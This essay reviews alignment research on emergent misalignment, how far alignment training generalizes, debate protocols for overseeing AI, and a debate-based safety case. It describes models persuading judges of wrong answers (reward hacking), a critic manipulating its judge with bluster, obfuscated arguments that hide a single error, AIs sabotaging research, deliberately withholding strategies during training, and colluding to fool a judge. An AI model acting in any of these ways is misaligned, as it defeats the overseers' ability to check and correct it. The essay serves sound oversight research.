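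The teaching control prevented less misalignment than it first appeared to. GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code for legitimate purposes gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class. For GPT-4o the figure was 0.3%. Giving a harmless reason for the bad behaviour therefore prevents most of the spread, but some models still misbehave when the prompt resembles the training setting.

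Wang and colleagues had seen a possible sign of this inside the model. The direction for dubious characters became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, although the model still passed their behavioural tests. Dubiński and colleagues later found that training data with 5% insecure code was enough to cause misbehaviour when the prompt asked for Python formatting. The two teams studied different models, but together their results suggest that the internal measure detected something the behavioural tests had missed.

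### How far alignment training spreads

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Lindsey works on Anthropic's interpretability team, which sees mostly failures because it investigates misbehaviour after it has happened, including attacks by AI systems on real computers and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. But Kutasov and colleagues also report a similar weakness. After training on the constitution, their models gave different answers depending on whether they were asked what Claude thinks or what "you" think, and Claude Opus 4.5 still showed this gap.

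OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) shows that the effect of training on narrow cases can weaken as the tests become less like the training documents. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, a second on as many about AIs that choose badly, and a third on neither. They then trained all three to reason about mathematics and code, without any safety training. On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the first copy behaved best and the second worst. In more realistic conversations, the first two scored about the same on most tests, and at least as well as the third. When the models had to carry out tasks, the three did not differ significantly on average.

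This seems to contradict Anthropic's success with documents and stories, but OpenAI's documents described AIs in general, while many of Anthropic's explained the character that one particular model should have. Also, one of the few tests on which OpenAI's good documents clearly beat the bad ones was a version of the same blackmail scenario. Blackmail may be unusually easy to influence in this way. If so, the fall from 65% to 19% that Anthropic reported is weaker evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour.

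Apart from the advice data, the best evidence against Lindsey's view comes from *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. The agents' best methods for reducing faults such as deception also worked on a held-out benchmark and in multi-turn audits. But each method targeted one known fault, and generalizing from one test of deception to another is a smaller step than generalizing from advice about a power grid to a decision about blackmail.

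## Breaking hard questions into parts that people can check

Testing a model on new situations works only if someone can tell whether it behaved well, and perhaps nobody can for a long research project or a large program. Decomposition can help when a person who can't judge the whole can judge each part. This also requires composition, which means combining the judgments of the parts into a judgment of the whole.

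### From small tasks to debate

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that many very hard questions can be split into small tasks, each of which a person could do without seeing the rest. On the podcast AXRP (2021), the researcher Beth Barnes described how developers could use this idea to train AI models. They first train a model to imitate a person doing small tasks. The person then works on a larger question by passing parts of it to the model, and the developers train a second model to imitate the person and the first model working together. Repeating this produces a model that imitates a tree of helpers. If every question splits into ten, three levels of splitting produce 1,000 small questions.

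In debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, a person has to judge only one of those 1,000. Two AIs disagree about an answer, and at each level they pick one part to argue about, until they reach a question the person can settle. The winner earns a reward, and training on these rewards should teach the AIs to give answers they can defend. Irving, Christiano and Amodei compared a debate to a game of Go, which shows which player is better even though it follows only one path through the possible moves.

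Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example in which one AI has written a large change to a program and another reviews it:

1. The reviewer claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The coder works through the function for that input and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer picks one step, a call to a library (code written by somebody else), and claims that the library doesn't behave as the coder assumes.
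4. The coder cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the company's servers run a different version from the one in the documentation.
6. The judge looks up the version number.

The judge never has to understand the program. The transfer argument is that a reviewer who knows of a real bug can keep choosing the part that contains it until anyone can see the bug, while every part of a correct program leads to a true statement. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proved that with perfect play, a judge limited to polynomial time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. This class includes all of NP. But perfect play can require unlimited computing power, which no real debater has.

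### One error in a thousand steps

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano describe tests in which people debated physics questions in front of human judges. They chose judges who answered all five critical reasoning questions correctly but missed at least one easy physics question. Such judges could follow an argument but would have found the debate questions hard to answer alone.

Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could make an ambiguous statement and later choose whichever meaning was more convenient. With AI debaters, the opponent can question a copy of the debater that was saved when it made the statement and has no access to the later exchanges. With people, a teammate who has read only the earlier part of the debate can answer instead.

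Even under all the new rules, a dishonest debater could still build an argument that both sides knew was wrong somewhere, though neither could find the faulty step. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, its conclusion follows only if all of them are true, and exactly one is false. The honest debater knows from other evidence that the conclusion is false, but she doesn't know which step is false. If the judge can check only one step per debate and she picks it at random, the judge will see a correct step in 999 debates out of 1,000 and decide for the wrong side. Checking 100 steps raises her chance of finding the error to 10%, and a 95% chance takes 950 checks.

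The judge can't just reject long arguments, because honest ones may be as long. If all 1,000 steps are true, a dishonest opponent can still say there is probably an error somewhere, and the judge again sees one correct step. Even a judge who is 99.9% sure of each step, with independent doubts about each, should be only about 37% sure that all 1,000 are true. In the honest physics arguments, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single statement to decide for the right side, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

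They also show how to construct such arguments. To defend a false conclusion F, a debater picks a statement A that nobody in the debate can settle and that is as likely to be true as false. She claims that A is true and that A implies F. The first claim is wrong if A is false, and the second is wrong if A is true. To defend A, she picks another unsettled statement B and claims that B implies A, and that if B implies A, then A is true. Both of these claims hold if A is true, and exactly one fails if A is false. She defends the claim that A implies F in the same way, which makes four claims with still only one error. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of which is wrong.

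More capable debaters may not be able to find the error either. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number. A quick test shows that it isn't prime, but nobody has published its factors. A dishonest debater can claim that it has no factors below some number X and none above X. One of these claims must be false, but the opponent may be unable to tell which, because anyone who always could would be able to find a factor in about a thousand steps by repeatedly halving the range. Barnes and Christiano admit that a judge might see through this trick, because factoring is known to be much harder than testing for primes. They found no such clue in the physics arguments.

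They could build obfuscated arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They published examples without win rates, so the tests show that the tactic exists but not how often it would succeed. Unlike the pieces of a Rubik's Cube, which are non-serializable subgoals, these steps stay correct once somebody has checked them. But there are too many steps to check, and nothing indicates where to look.

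One possible solution is to make the debaters write out the whole argument, so that a program trained to imitate a human judge can check every step. But *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that a version people can follow may be far too long to write down, even if the AI's own reasoning is short. An expert, for example, may recognise an answer from experience but need hundreds of steps to justify it to a beginner.

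### Prover–estimator debate

In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a game in which the honest side no longer has to find the error. The prover, Alice, defends an answer, while the estimator, Bob, only says how likely claims are to be true.

1. Alice gives an answer, and Bob estimates the probability that the original claim is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims.
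3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each one.
4. Alice picks one subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right.
5. They repeat steps 2 to 4 with that subclaim until they reach one that the judge can settle.

Alice gains if Bob's estimate is wrong in the direction she named and loses if it is wrong in the other direction, by an amount that depends on the size of the error. In the last round, the judge's verdict determines the error. In earlier rounds, the test is whether Bob's new estimates fit his previous one.

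In the argument with one error in 1,000 steps, treated here as a single round for simplicity, Bob says that exactly one step is false and that each is equally likely to be the one. He can therefore give every step a 99.9% probability of being true and still consistently hold that the conclusion is false. Alice doesn't know where the error is either. If she says that Bob's estimate for some step is too low, she gains 0.001 in 999 cases out of 1,000 and loses 0.999 in the remaining case, which averages to zero. The opposite bet also averages zero, so she gains nothing from obfuscation.

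Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this works in general. Whatever strategy Alice uses, Bob can compute estimates that she can't distinguish from the truth, on average over many questions, and he doesn't need to do much more work than she does. But their construction of Bob's strategy uses the correct answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find the strategy in some other way. The bound on Bob's work also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about a billion for ten subclaims, so Alice has to split each claim into only a few parts.

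The game rejects some honest arguments. Suppose all 1,000 steps are true, and a dishonest Bob gives the same estimates as before. He is completely wrong about the conclusion but off by only 0.001 on each step, so Alice can win almost nothing from him. The game can't distinguish this argument from the obfuscated one, so it rejects both.

Honest arguments therefore need to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being misjudged, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of being wrong. The 1,000-step argument has ρ = 1,000, because misjudging one randomly chosen step always makes the conclusion wrong, even though each step has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being misjudged.

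Suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the question is whether most studies do. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to change the answer. If we choose those 100 at random, each of the 400 has a 1/4 chance of being wrong, and the conclusion is wrong every time, so ρ is 4.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider stability a reasonable demand, since we should distrust any conclusion that depends on many vague judgements all being right. Mathematical proofs are unstable, but debaters could write them in Lean. Claims that are both vague and fragile are harder. For example, one hidden act of sabotage makes "nothing in this project is sabotage" false, and Lean can't check what counts as sabotage. The protocol stays safe in such cases because it rejects arguments it can't verify, but then it doesn't give an answer.

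The main theorem in the first version of the paper contained an error caused by its definition of stability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and the corrected version of July 2026 lists them as authors.

### A limit on debate

In October 2026 the same three researchers and Brown-Cohen published *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a simpler game for the same class of arguments. After Alice splits a claim, Bob can either show that her argument is too sensitive to small errors, in which case she loses, or pick a subclaim to examine further.

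Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the papers on a subject support her claim, when fewer than half do. She must then have misreported at least a sixth of all the papers, which is a quarter of those she counts in her favour. If Bob checks one of those at random, he has at least a 1/4 chance of catching her, in which case he objects and she loses. If she says instead that 50 of 99 papers support her, a single misreported paper would be enough to overturn the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

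If checking a paper requires a further debate of the same kind, Bob's chance of catching a lie shrinks by a factor of four at each level. After three levels it is 1/64, so he needs some multiple of 64 debates to be confident of catching one. With 99 subclaims at each split, checking everything would require judging 970,299 small questions. Unlike the 2025 game, this one has a guarantee for each individual question, and honesty is the best strategy whatever the opponent does.

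Li and colleagues also prove a limit on protocols that can use human judgement only by asking questions and receiving verdicts. If a problem's best decomposition has sensitivity ρ at each of d levels, any such protocol needs on the order of ρ^d questions to find a flaw. So if one error in 1,000 steps can ruin an argument, finding it takes on the order of 1,000 questions, however clever the protocol's rules. Barnes and Christiano had suspected something similar in 2020, when they wrote that we may be able to trust only arguments whose flaws a random search would find. To do better, researchers would have to use knowledge of how people judge or special structure in the questions.

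### What happened in training

Guan and Hou (2026) were the first to train language models in prover–estimator debate, in *When Debate Fails*. The questions were about passages several thousand words long, and a stronger model stood in for the human judge. The training failed. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice hardly changed her behaviour. In a sample debate, her subclaims had little to do with the claim they were meant to support, and Bob gave all of them a probability near 50%.

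Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the incentives in the theory and what models can learn in training. Their models were also small, with one to eight billion parameters, and could barely split a claim sensibly. The debates were short and no debater tried to hide an error, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol stops obfuscation.

A simpler kind of debate has worked better. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Google DeepMind model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker model as the judge. When the judge saw only the solution, the solver soon learned to persuade it of wrong answers, an example of reward hacking. The rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. In the debate version, a second copy of the model criticised each solution before the judge decided.

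Accuracy peaked at 72.6% without the critic, 74.7% with it, and 77.3% with training on the correct answers. The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the first and last figures, a measure researchers also use for weak-to-strong generalization. It also kept accuracy near its peak for much longer, which is more useful than the two extra points because without correct answers nobody would know when to stop training.

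The critic exploited the judge too. In early runs it wrote longer and longer criticisms and won almost every time, until Kenton and colleagues limited its criticisms to 150 words. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton describe how the critic used bold type and capital letters and told the judge that the solution contained a catastrophic, irrefutable flaw. A word limit reduces such bluster, but it may also prevent the critic from explaining a subtle mistake. This debate did not involve splitting claims into subclaims, so we can learn little about composition from its success.

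Other tests suggest that the judge has to be fairly capable. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, compared debate with advice from a single AI on questions about code, logic and mathematics. Debate did better only if the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reported that debate helped people correct themselves, even after accounting for their prior beliefs. With weaker language models as judges, the effects ranged from significant improvements to losses of accuracy. The results with people are encouraging for human oversight, but developers who train on millions of debates will have to use AI judges for most of them.

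### A safety case built on debate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, outlined what one might look like in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025). Their example is a slightly superhuman AI that does research inside an AI company. They consider in detail the danger that the AI sabotages the research, for example by faking results.

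In the scenario, the AI works in a data centre with no outside connection. It receives a question, works for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The paper is checked through repeated debates, and the company then resets the data centre. The safety case has four main claims.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the AI to play debate about as well as it can | A proof that good strategies don't take too much computation; signs that training has levelled off; a guarantee that the AI isn't avoiding strategies that would win | Proof and experiment, but no method yet for the guarantee |
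| An AI that plays well gives correct answers, with few exceptions | A proof that obfuscated arguments lose; trial debates that measure how often people misjudge; evidence that the arguments are stable | Proof and experiment, but nothing yet for stability |
| The error rate stays low while the AI is in use | Continued training on the new work, and checks that it is set up properly | Mostly empirical |
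| So few errors can't cause unacceptable harm | An analysis of how many bad actions sabotage would take | Empirical estimates and a calculation |

The last claim depends on how many bad actions sabotage would take. If the AI takes 1,000 actions in a run and at most 1% of them are bad, it can take up to ten bad actions. To be cautious, Buhl and colleagues assume that it uses them as harmfully as possible. The claim holds if sabotage would take 50 bad actions, but fails if it would take five. This part of the argument therefore fails in settings where a single action could be disastrous.

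The guarantee in the first row concerns exploration hacking. An AI might deliberately never try certain good arguments, so that training can't reinforce them. Debate would then level off without having made the AI honest, which could look like success from outside. Buhl and colleagues list several ideas for detecting exploration hacking but call it a major gap. They conclude that the argument as a whole is not strong with current techniques.

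*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment researchers more generally for using safety cases mostly to justify a finished system. In industries with a long tradition of safety cases, engineers use them throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards. The debate sketch is less open to this criticism than a case based only on tests of a finished model, because it specifies how to train and run the system. But it starts from a technique and sets out what would make that technique sufficient, whereas an engineer would usually start from the hazards.

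### Parts that can fail together

The four claims form a chain, so all of them have to be true. If each has a 90% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is about 66%. If at most one of them can be false, the chance is 60%. Some of the claims rest on chains of their own, so the uncertainty accumulates much as it does in a long debate.

Buhl and colleagues suggest making up for this by combining several independent arguments for safety, such as ones based on debate, behavioural tests and the model's internals. But these arguments may all fail under the same conditions, as repeated experiments can when they rest on one analogy.

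Brown-Cohen and Kenton note that debate gives accurate results only if both AIs try as hard as they can to win. If the AIs already had goals of their own, they could cooperate to fool the judge, so training has to start with models that aren't misaligned enough to do this. OpenAI's plan for weak-to-strong generalization makes a similar assumption. If the starting model does have hidden goals, both techniques may fail at once, so combining them would add much less safety than combining two independent techniques. A method of detecting hidden goals from a model's activations would complement either one better, provided it didn't depend on the model's cooperation.

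### Whether to start with the hardest part

Researchers also disagree about how much a solved part is worth when other parts remain unsolved. In 2025 John Wentworth argued that solutions to subproblems are worthless unless they generalize robustly. Ryan Greenblatt replied that many fields advance without one central bottleneck.

*Focus on the Hardest Part First*, a post on an alignment forum, makes a related argument for starting with the hardest part of a plan. Suppose a plan needs solutions to A, B and C, and C looks very hard. If C is impossible, the work on A and B is wasted. Working on A may be especially tempting because it gives a constant feeling of progress. But if C has a 10% chance of being solved, the plan has at most a 10% chance of success, even with perfect solutions to A and B. The post makes an exception for work on A that helps with C or reveals whether C is solvable.

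Commenters objected that easier problems build up tools and intuition, and that A and B may be useful in some other plan. One described a company that wants the calendar in its childcare booking app to be always available and always up to date, even when a phone loses its connection. Nobody can guarantee both, but the company can still do well if it accepts an occasional wrong entry. The author replied that a company can make a bit more money by solving a problem a bit better, whereas an alignment plan that is 90% complete may provide no safety.

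Both sides have a point, because a part can be useful for one purpose and worthless for another. The critic in Google DeepMind's experiment makes training more accurate whether or not anyone solves exploration hacking, which fits Greenblatt's view that the field advances on many fronts. But a company can't use that result to show that its AI is safe while its safety case lacks a guarantee against exploration hacking. For that purpose, exploration hacking is the C of the plan, and better debate protocols don't make up for it. Researchers can start on it now with an auxiliary problem suggested by Buhl and colleagues, in which they build models that hold back during training and see which methods can detect it.
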